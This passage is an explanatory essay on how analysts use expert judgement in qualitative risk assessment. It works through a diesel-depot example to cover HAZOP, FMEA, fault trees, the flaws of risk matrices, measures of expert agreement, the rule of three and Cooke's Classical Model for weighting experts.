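# Expert judgement and data in qualitative risk assessment, and when expert disagreement calls for a statistical test

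## How analysts rank the causes of a hazard

Risk assessment is working out what could go wrong with a system or activity, how likely that is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide what to do about it. A hazard is a state of the system that can cause harm, and Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) add in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that nothing else needs to go wrong first. Analysts express likelihood and harm as measured or modelled numbers in a quantitative assessment, and as words or ordered categories, such as "remote" or "critical", in a qualitative one. They often choose a qualitative assessment because nobody has counted the relevant events or because counting them would cost too much.

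When counts are missing, analysts ask people who know the system. *Formal Expert Judgement* (Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin, 2005), an overview for the European Commission's research centre, defines a judgement as an inference that goes beyond statements of fact or data, and an expert judgement as one that requires special expertise. Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining and recording expert judgements. Rosqvist (2003), in *On the use of expert judgement in the qualification of risk assessment*, observes that most steps of an assessment need expert judgement, from identifying hazards to comparing the options for dealing with them.

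Suppose a depot keeps diesel in a steel tank. The tank has leaked several times, but nobody kept a log, and the manager has money to fix only one or two things this year. A process engineer, a maintenance fitter, an operator and a safety officer meet to list the ways diesel could escape and rank them. They settle on four causes: (A) overfilling during a delivery, (B) corrosion of the tank floor, (C) a worn gasket at the outlet valve and (D) a truck hitting the pipework.

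### Where the list comes from

The team could have reached that list in several ways, including a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The chemical company ICI laid the basis for HAZOP in 1963, and IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is now the international guide. Haugen and Rausand's *HAZOP* describes the procedure. The team divides the plant into sections, picks a point in one of them (a "node", such as the filling line), and states how the process should behave there. It then combines a parameter such as flow, level or temperature with each of a short set of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, reverse. For example, "more" with "level" gives overfilling, and "other than" with "composition" gives petrol delivered into a diesel tank. For each deviation that seems credible, the team works out causes, consequences and existing safeguards,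 and a secretary records them on a worksheet with any action required.

The guide words make the search orderly, but people still decide which deviations are credible and how much they matter. Haugen and Rausand say that success depends partly on the team's sense of proportion about severity, and they warn of studies in which a few members dominate or engineers defend their own designs. The truck fits no process parameter neatly, so the team will record it on the worksheet only if someone looking for causes of "no flow" happens to think about traffic.

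In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each part of a system, or each step of a process, and consider how it could fail and what would follow. For example, a floor plate can pit, a gasket can harden or a level gauge can stick. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the version that hospitals use, in which a team from several disciplines draws a flowchart of a risky process, lists the possible failures at each step, scores each failure and recommends changes. The team relies on judgement both to identify possible failures and to score them.

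In a fault tree, the analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works back to the faults that would produce it. An OR gate joins faults that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins faults that must occur together. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in the NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, call the smallest combinations of faults that can cause the top event "minimal cut sets". If the top event is "diesel escapes", then corrosion, a failed gasket and a truck strike each form a cut set on their own. Overfilling might need two faults in the same delivery, a stuck gauge and a failed alarm. Suppose the gauge sticks in 1 delivery in 100 and the alarm fails in 1 in 50. If the faults are independent, both occur in 1 delivery in 5,000. If the gauge and alarm depend on the same float, a single jam disables both, and the chance may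 be nearer 1 in 100.

So the structure of a fault tree can matter more than the numbers in it, and the analyst chooses that structure. According to the NASA manual, a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. After a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, NASA abandoned quantitative risk analysis in favour of FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

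### From a list to a ranking

The depot team then rates each cause on the list on two scales, likelihood and severity, and looks up the pair of ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with one scale on each axis. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends axes that cover every outcome considered possible, typically in three to eight bands each. The grid below, turned on its side, is from the American military standard MIL-STD-882C, as reproduced in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021).

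| | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Critical | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| Marginal | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The team rates overfilling as occasional and critical, which makes it a high risk. Corrosion (remote, critical), a dripping gasket (frequent, negligible) and a truck strike (improbable, catastrophic) are all medium. A high rating calls for action, so the manager buys a better level alarm. The manager can afford one more repair, but the three remaining causes are tied.

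Analysts usually break such a tie by numbering the categories and combining the numbers. One method is to score likelihood from 1 (improbable) to 5 (frequent) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), then multiply the scores. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix of the same size that uses another rule. Wall describes this rule as a product, but the cells contain a weighted sum, 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the severity score, and Wall could find no reason for the coding. A third method is to assume that each step in severity is ten times worse than the last and score severity as 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before multiplying.

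| Cause | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Army rule | Product, tenfold severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Overfilling | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 300 |
| B. Corrosion | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 200 |
| C. Gasket | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| D. Truck strike | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 1,000 |

The truck strike ranks last under the first rule, second under the second and first under the third, even though the experts' ratings stay the same. These ratings are on ordinal scales, where numbers record only order, so 4 is worse than 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Any relabelling that keeps the order represents the experts' judgements equally well, but it can change how the products of the ratings rank. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as litres or leaks per year, on which "twice as much" has a meaning.

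FMEA has the same weakness with one more factor. Its risk priority number (RPN) is

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability,

with each score usually from 1 to 10 and the detectability score rising as the failure gets harder to notice. Shebl and colleagues give a neat illustration. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192. Raise the severity of each by one point and they become 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, so the same one-point step adds 64 in one case and 24 in the other, and a failure of severity 4 now outranks one of severity 9. Perhaps it should, if it happens often enough. The scales contain nothing that could settle the matter. Shebl and colleagues also pass on a count by an earlier critic, Bowles: only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN at all, and 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 different ways.

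Practitioners know this but still use the method. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy with particle beams, relies on an RPN analysis but acknowledges in an appendix that multiplying the scores is not formally valid and that averaging them across raters is not justified either.

### Cox's critique of the matrix

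A team can rank risks in the wrong order even if it never multiplies anything. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. In one example, which Krisper retells, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent in the military matrix. The first leak gets a medium rating because an ounce is negligible, while the second gets a high rating because ten pounds is marginal or critical. But five ounces an hour for 168 hours is 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, so the lower-rated leak spills more than five times as much fuel per week.

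The comparison assumes that a pound of fuel does the same harm however it escapes. If the drip collects in a tray and the ten pounds run into a drain, the matrix ranks the two correctly. But the ranking then depends on a judgement about where the fuel ends up, which the ratings don't include.

The reversal happens because a matrix's cells are rectangles, while points of equal risk lie on a falling curve if risk is likelihood times severity. These curves cut across cells, leaving some larger and smaller risks on the wrong sides of the borders. Cox therefore required only weak consistency, meaning that every point in a top-rated (red) cell should carry more risk than every point in a bottom-rated (green) one. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a red cell then cannot share an edge with a green one or lie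 in the lowest row or column, so a consistent matrix needs at least three colours. With two further conditions, roughly that colours change gradually and that equal risks get equal colours at the extremes, a three-by-three matrix has only one permissible colouring: green along the lowest row and column, red in the opposite corner, and yellow elsewhere.

Even that matrix can rank a cause in a yellow cell above a riskier one in a green cell. If both scales run from 0 to 1, a cause with likelihood 0.30 and severity 0.95 has a risk of 0.285 and lands in green, while a cause with 0.35 on both has a risk of about 0.12 and lands in yellow. The military matrix satisfies both rules about red and green cells but still reverses the two fuel leaks, because one is high and the other medium, and weak consistency does not cover that pair. Many matrices in use break even these rules. JPT's *Risk management*,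 an article for petroleum engineers, found illogical colouring in most of the papers examined.

Cox found that a risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss when their frequency falls as their severity rises. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides each axis at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A cause with severity 0.6 then has frequency 0.15 and risk 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. A cause with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a higher risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Every cause rated medium has a lower risk than every cause rated low, so the matrix misorders any two causes it puts in different categories. Safety work tends to produce this pattern because people put most effort into making the worst events rare.

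*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a risk matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian prevalence figures. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, the kind of strong negative correlation under which Cox warned that matrices can do worse than random. The matrix still put the infections in the right categories, though its "low" category held risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only after the researchers added invented data points that fitted the same trend. This was an easy test, with only twelve infections and none in the high cells, but it suggests that although a matrix can do worse than random, perhaps it usually doesn't.

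The more ordinary complaint, that risk matrices distinguish poorly between hazards, seems the more serious one for the depot. Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix may separate severe hazards from trivial ones, but it is a poor tool for choosing between corrosion, a gasket and a truck, which was the choice the manager had left. Matrices remain popular despite this. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe their spread into weather warnings around the world.

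Krisper would drop matrices and have experts estimate ranges in real units. This would fix the arithmetic, but the log of leaks would still be missing and the ranges would come from the same four people. Rae and colleagues, who reviewed quantitative risk assessment, think many of its flaws are equally present in qualitative assessment. They also point out that experience can do little to correct such assessments. If an analysis predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident is almost no evidence that the analysis was right.

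### Agreement and correctness

The depot's ranking can be judged on its reliability and its validity, which are easily confused. Reliability is the extent to which different assessors, or one assessor at different times, give the same answer. Validity is the extent to which the answer matches what it is meant to describe. Rae and colleagues explain that reliability comes first because, if teams applying one method to one plant get very different results, most of them must be wrong. Poor reliability therefore limits accuracy, but good reliability does not guarantee it, so studies of agreement can refute a claim of accuracy but cannot confirm one.

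In a study by Shebl and colleagues, agreement between teams would have misled because both overlooked omitted doses. Two hospital teams each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, and the researchers compared the results with the hospitals' own incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, nine were of kinds that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The numbers are small, and staff do not report every incident.

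Errors in judgement also take two forms: bias, which is error in one direction, and noise, which is unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case. Suppose the gasket leaks 10 times a year. One panel of four estimates 18, 19, 21 and 22, and another estimates 2, 6, 14 and 18. The first panel has little noise but a bias of 10, while the second has no bias but a lot of noise. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which comes to 100 + 2.5 = 102.5 for the first panel and 0 + 40 = 40 for the second. The first panel is therefore less accurate, even though its members agree more closely. Averaging its estimates does not remove the bias, whereas the average of the second panel's estimates happens to be exactly right. A manager who does not know the true figure can see only the scatter, not the bias.

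The scatter is at least measurable. For rankings, the standard measure is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which runs from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings):

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of experts, n is the number of causes, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each cause's rank total and the average rank total. Suppose three of the depot's experts rank the causes separately, giving 1 to the most important.

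| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of ranks | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

The average sum is 7.5, so the differences are −3.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Their squares add up to S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 12.25 = 29. The denominator is 9 × (64 − 4) = 540, and W = 348/540, or about 0.64. (The formula assumes that nobody ties two causes. Ties call for a correction.)

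This apparently fair agreement could be due to chance. If three experts ranked the causes at random, W would average one third and would reach 0.64 or more about 15% of the time. W also doesn't show which experts agree. The rank correlation is 0.8 between experts 1 and 2, 0.6 between 1 and 3, and zero between 2 and 3. Finally, W measures agreement and not accuracy, so it would be 1 if all three experts had ranked the causes 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order was the reverse.

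Other kinds of answer need other measures. When two raters sort cases into categories, Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation measures the share of total variance that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from differences between raters or residual error.

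Analysts disagree about what the manager should do with three rankings like these. Some would let the experts discuss their differences and then rely on their judgement, because people who work with the tank know things that no record contains. Others would score each expert on questions with known answers, then combine their judgements by a fixed rule that gives more weight to those who scored well. Others would start logging the leaks and would not trust any ranking until they had tested it against the log.

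## The case for relying on expert judgement

People who know a site can name events that could cause a leak but have never happened there, and so are missing from its records. For example, if no truck has ever hit a depot's pipework, the depot's log of leaks will not include truck strikes, however carefully the manager keeps it. A safety officer who has watched drivers reverse past the outlet valve can still add a truck strike to the list of possible causes.

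Experts can also reason from how things work. Water sinks beneath diesel and steel rusts where water lies, so the process engineer expects the tank floor to fail before the walls, even if nobody has seen its underside. Experts can also judge whether old data still fit. If the depot switches to biodiesel, which attacks some of the rubbers used in gaskets, the old gasket records describe seals under different conditions, and someone has to decide how much they still apply. A statistician who wants to use the records needs that decision too, because it can't be made from the records alone.

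*Manual of Procedures for Wildlife Disease Risk Analysis* (Jakob-Hoff, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2014), written as guidance for the World Organisation for Animal Health (OIE) and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), describes a mass death of penguins from aspergillosis, a fungal disease. The fungus seemed to be the hazard until the risk assessors discussed the case and concluded that the infection resulted from chronic stress caused by offshore mining and fishing. Even an accurate count of infected penguins would have wrongly suggested that the fungus was the underlying cause.

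In another of their cases, assessors had to decide whether data from one country applied to another. Conservationists wanted to bring white-tailed sea eagles from eastern Europe to the United Kingdom, and the assessors asked whether the eagles might bring West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread among birds and to people. They thought an imported eagle was unlikely to be infected, but that if one was, other birds would very probably catch the virus, because mosquitoes that bite birds are common in the British summer. The virus had caused epidemics among songbirds in the United States, but British birds already carried antibodies to it and had suffered no epidemic, perhaps because related viruses had given them some protection. The assessors judged the overall risk to be low. They may have been wrong about the protection, but more data on American birds would not have shown whether they were.

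Jakob-Hoff and colleagues draw a general policy from such cases. Data on wildlife disease are generally scant, so most assessments are qualitative. They regard qualitative and quantitative methods as equally valid, and advise starting with a qualitative assessment and adding numbers only if the assessors need further insight. They also warn against combining arbitrary scores. However, one of their own examples, which ranks diseases of the kakapo, a rare New Zealand parrot, multiplies ordinal scores and so has the same defect as the depot's multiplied scores.

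*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), which sets out the European Food Safety Authority's approach, describes expert judgement as essential. It also recommends that assessors express their overall uncertainty in numbers as far as they can, because words are ambiguous and can hide value judgements. The "low" risk from the eagles, for example, could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. This recommendation seems right, and it does not weaken the case for relying on experts, because a probability that an expert supplies is still an expert judgement.

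### What a clean record can show

The rarer an event is, the less a record can reveal about it. Suppose every delivery to the depot carries the same small chance p of a truck strike, independently of the others. The chance of n deliveries without a strike is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications at all, provided that they had more than 30 patients.

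With 200 deliveries a year, four years without a strike gives an upper bound of 3/800, or one strike in 267 deliveries. That rate would mean three strikes every four years, so the clean record rules out very little. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the depot would need about three million deliveries without a strike, which would take 15,000 years. A single strike in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million deliveries.

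The same arithmetic applies in safety engineering. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, cite the software engineer Martyn Thomas's point that standards for safety-critical systems set failure targets too low for anyone to demonstrate. Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, gives the figures from the international standard IEC 61508. For a system in continuous use, the least demanding grade requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one unit. The most demanding grade would take at least 34,000 years. Running a hundred units side by side would cut the 34 years to four months, but only if the test matched real operating conditions and nobody changed the design in the meantime. Thomas doubts that even an extraordinary amount of testing could show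 a rate better than one failure in 10,000 hours.

In *Engineering Judgement* (2004), Thomas remarks that without convincing evidence, engineering judgement "seems our only recourse", then quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's jibe that engineers who use the term are about to make up numbers. Judgement can be inaccurate even when a lack of data makes it necessary. In 2003, Thomas proposed accepting only independently reviewed proofs or statistically valid tests, and making any compromise explicit. Rae and Alexander say that experts who approve such a system are in practice endorsing its design and the process behind it, even if they express their approval as a probability.

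But experts can sometimes improve on the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, so by the rule of three its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. Suppose a radiologist expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. The paper represents this opinion as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a proportion, with parameters 0.042 and 27.96. The opinion then carries as much weight as seeing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients without a reaction raises the second parameter to 194.96 and lowers the 95%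 upper bound to 0.11%.

An analyst who leaves out expert opinion must still choose a starting distribution, so the answer is not neutral. The distributions meant to express ignorance give upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. However, the figure of 0.11% assumes that the new agent resembles the old one, and 167 patients are too few to reveal a mistake in that assumption. If the true risk were 1%, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

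A bound that looks cautious can also mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 negative results. If the false-positive rate is 3/13,000, the upper bound from the rule of three, she had about a 2% chance of having the disorder. An estimate that drew on medical experts put the chance at about 5%. The bound was cautious about the test's error rate, but using a high false-positive rate lowered the estimate of the baby's risk.

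### Where an expert's advantage could come from

Rae and Alexander find three plausible reasons why an expert's forecast might be better than anyone else's. The expert may have private information, such as memories of leaks that nobody wrote down. The expert may have domain knowledge, understanding the causes well enough to reason or calculate from them. Or the expert may be good at forecasting in general.

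Private information probably helps the depot's fitter judge gasket leaks, which are frequent. Rae and Alexander think it doesn't help with major accidents, because nobody has seen enough of them. The few an expert remembers happened under other conditions and may mislead. Such memories can also make experts overconfident, so that they give narrower ranges than lay people but are no more accurate.

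Rae and Alexander discuss a large forecasting tournament in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who repeatedly predicted real events well. The researchers linked this success to intelligence, practice with probabilities, motivation and discussion with other forecasters. But the questions were about the news, especially politics, so the superforecasters may simply have known more about current affairs, rather than being better at forecasting in general. The only way to identify good forecasters is by their record, and forecasts of very rare accidents don't produce one. Scoring experts on other quantities with known answers is an attempt to get round this problem.

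Domain knowledge is the strongest reason to rely on expert judgement. Engineers can calculate the loads in a structure or model the spread of a fire because they know the laws that govern how the system changes. They still have to choose a model and its inputs, but Rae and Alexander presume that expertise helps with both. Expertise helps most when a few physical laws from one field govern the outcome, and least when it is unclear what the model should include. For example, it helps more in predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature than in predicting how governments will respond.

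For this reason Rae and Alexander grant experts special standing only for "well understood local causal mechanisms". An engineer at the depot would have that standing on how fast standing water thins a steel plate, but not on how often a tired driver will reverse into a pipe, though the manager may well ask the engineer for both numbers.

Rae and Alexander cite the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who holds that a little domain knowledge improves a forecast but that more adds nothing. If he is right, a competent engineer would serve the depot as well as the best in the country. But Armstrong's claim is about the accuracy of forecasts, and an expert may still notice a cause that everyone else had missed.

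The source of the experts' advantage also affects how an analyst should question them. Analysts often break a forecast into small parts, ask for a number for each and combine the answers. Rae and Alexander think this makes sense if the experts hold information that the analyst lacks. But domain experts are valuable because they understand how the parts fit together, and a questionnaire that fixes the structure in advance wastes that understanding.

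"Local" matters as much as "well understood". The judge Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that contractors had written the aircraft's safety case, the document arguing that it was safe to fly. The safety case was very long but missed obvious risks, and Haddon-Cave said it lacked vital input from the people who operated the aircraft.

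### When experience teaches

Much expert judgement involves no calculation. A fitter looks at a valve and feels that it will not last the winter. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when such intuitions deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, and Gary Klein had studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly didn't. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something from memory. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and a person who has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that expertise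 emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The cues did indicate infection, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme on them.

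Weather forecasters also do well, at least with ordinary weather. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, cite a 1985 evaluation in which US National Weather Service forecasters predicted some kinds of weather more accurately than the statistical methods then available. The forecasters could see the output of those methods, so their judgement added to the statistics. They also got detailed feedback, and their forecasts could not affect the weather. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are better at predicting routine temperature and rain than hail, and they think that most professionals are similarly skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

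An assessor of major accidents is in a much worse position. Steel and diesel behave predictably enough, but a major accident usually needs several things to go wrong together, perhaps in a combination that nobody has seen before. Feedback is even scarcer, and Wright and colleagues suggest that assessors of major nuclear hazards may get none. Acting on the assessor's advice can also make the available feedback less informative. If the depot's team ranks corrosion first and the manager relines the tank floor, the absence of a leak afterwards does not show whether the ranking was right. The assessor's confidence does not help either, because Kahneman and Klein find that people cannot reliably tell their sound intuitions from their faulty ones.

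This is a serious objection to ranking rare accidents by intuition. It is weaker against reasoning from mechanisms, because an engineer who calculates when a thinning plate will fail is not relying on recognition. The objection also doesn't show that a better method is available. Statistical formulas have often beaten clinicians, but Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula needs a body of similar cases, an outcome that can be measured reliably, and conditions that are unlikely to change. For major accidents, at least the similar cases are missing.

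### Experts and lay people

A more direct objection is that experts judge risks no more accurately than lay people do. The usual source is a 2001 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, who found little evidence that experts were more accurate. This was mostly because the studies they reviewed had not tested accuracy. Wright and colleagues explain that the studies compared members of the public with toxicologists, nuclear scientists and other specialists, and most found that the specialists saw less risk. Only one study measured whose answers were closer to the truth.

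In that study, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of deaths each year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three lay groups. However, there were only 15 experts, and they are unlikely to have had expert knowledge of mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans alike. The lay groups may also have considered whether people choose a risk or can control it, because the researchers had not made it clear that they would compare the answers with death figures.

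The review therefore shows that the common belief in experts' superior accuracy rested on one weak study, but not that experts and lay people are equally accurate. Rae and Alexander take a harsher view. They think the apparent disagreement among the experts in these studies strongly suggests that the experts were also inaccurate, because judgements must be reliable to be accurate.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe later did measure accuracy, comparing life insurance underwriters with students as the lay group. Both groups ranked causes of death in roughly the right order but overestimated how likely they were. The students did just as well as the underwriters at estimating the likelihoods directly. The underwriters were significantly better only at judging how many times more common or more lethal one cause was than another, and the difference was small. Wright and colleagues suspect that underwriters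 get too little feedback to learn from. Trainees are marked on how closely they match their seniors, and a bad decision may not come to light for twenty years.

The result is discouraging for experts who estimate frequencies. But the underwriters were recalling death rates across a population, which an insurer can look up in a table. They did not have to find an unlisted cause of death or work out how a change in treatment would alter the death rate from a disease. The best argument for relying on experts is that they can answer such questions, and the test did not examine that ability.

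## The case for scoring and combining experts

Researchers could compare underwriters with students because the true death rates were on record. Analysts check each member of a panel in the same way when they score experts on questions with known answers. On this view, analysts should test an expert's judgement like any other data.

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue that suitable test questions exist wherever there is real expertise, because experts are useful where people have measured related things but cannot measure the quantity itself. A panel isn't needed for the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, and shouldn't be asked about the inclinations of a god, because no measurement bears on them. Lethal doses for humans suit a panel because toxicologists can't poison people to find them but have data on animals. Goossens and Cooke,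 in *Expert judgement*, add the spread of a toxic cloud, which engineers can measure one kilometre from the source but not fifty.

Cooke and Goossens also have a political reason for scoring experts. Experts on an uncertain matter will disagree, and each answer will suit somebody's interests. If everyone involved agrees on a method of combining the answers before seeing the result, anyone who later rejects the result has to say what was wrong with the method. Cooke and Goossens call this rational consensus. They contrast it with giving each interest group the same number of seats, and with surveying opinion in a field. In such a survey, an analyst might give an eccentric member of a five-person panel a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 because that expert's view is unrepresentative of the field.

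### How the Classical Model works

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known scoring method, the Classical Model, at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that data can support or undermine.

The analyst first writes seed questions, whose numerical answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the experts do not. Goossens and Cooke consider ten enough. For the depot, one might be: "Of 100 diesel tanks that an inspector opened last year, how many had a pitted floor?" Each expert replies with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one (the median), and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.

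The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts how many true values fall in each. Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, with these results:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Expert A, true values | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
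| Expert B, true values | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Expert B's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten. To measure the mismatch, the analyst calculates

T = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share in interval i and sᵢ is the observed share. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For A, T = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111), or about 1.5. For B, T = 20 × (0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln 0.444), or about 15.0.

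If an expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed is then about 0.68 for A and 0.002 for B. This p-value is the expert's statistical accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, which older papers call the calibration score. A statistician would normally use a p-value as small as B's to reject a hypothesis, but here it is used only as a score.

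An expert could score well on accuracy by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and adds a margin at each end. The score measures how far the expert's distribution departs from an even spread over that interval:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ),

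where wᵢ is the share of the whole interval that lies in the expert's interval i. Suppose the interval for the question about pitted floors runs from 0 to 100. A answers 10, 30 and 70, which gives widths of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30 and a score of 0.29. B answers 38, 40 and 44 and scores 2.27. The analyst averages these scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information. If the scores on this question are typical, A gets 0.68 × 0.29 = 0.20 and B gets 0.0018 × 2.27 = 0.004, so A has 98% of the weight despite being far less informative. Cooke and Goossens intended accuracy to dominate. Accuracy scores in one panel can differ by a factor of ten thousand, while information scores rarely differ by more than roughly a factor of ten and mainly separate experts who are about equally accurate.

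The model also gives no weight to any expert whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, combines the remaining experts each time, scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the best score. Some cut-off is necessary to make the weights a proper scoring rule, which means that experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

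Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' full probability distributions for the target question. In one variant, the analyst recalculates the weights for every question, so that experts count for less where they give wide ranges.

The Classical Model scores an expert's answers as a set because scoring each answer separately can reward the wrong thing. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) gives the example of two forecasters who each state probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days and so on, which is perfect calibration. For the second, it never rains on days rated below 50% and always rains on the others. The usual quadratic score, averaged over the days, is 0.665 for the first forecaster and 0.835 for the second, even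 though the second's probabilities are badly wrong. Cooke takes this as an argument against such scores, but a farmer would prefer the second forecaster, whose forecasts always show whether it will rain. The Classical Model suits an analyst who needs to use the stated probabilities without adjustment, as in a risk calculation.

The choice of seed questions matters as much as the arithmetic. In a study of Dutch flood defences, the seed questions, about water levels roughly 2 metres above a baseline, were closely related to the target questions, about levels above 3.5 metres. In a study of space debris, the seed questions asked how many tracked fragments entered orbit in particular years. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers fluctuated, so Cooke and Goossens count the choice as a failure. A full study also takes one to three months of someone's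 work, which is a lot for a small problem such as a leaking gasket at a depot.

### How well the weights perform

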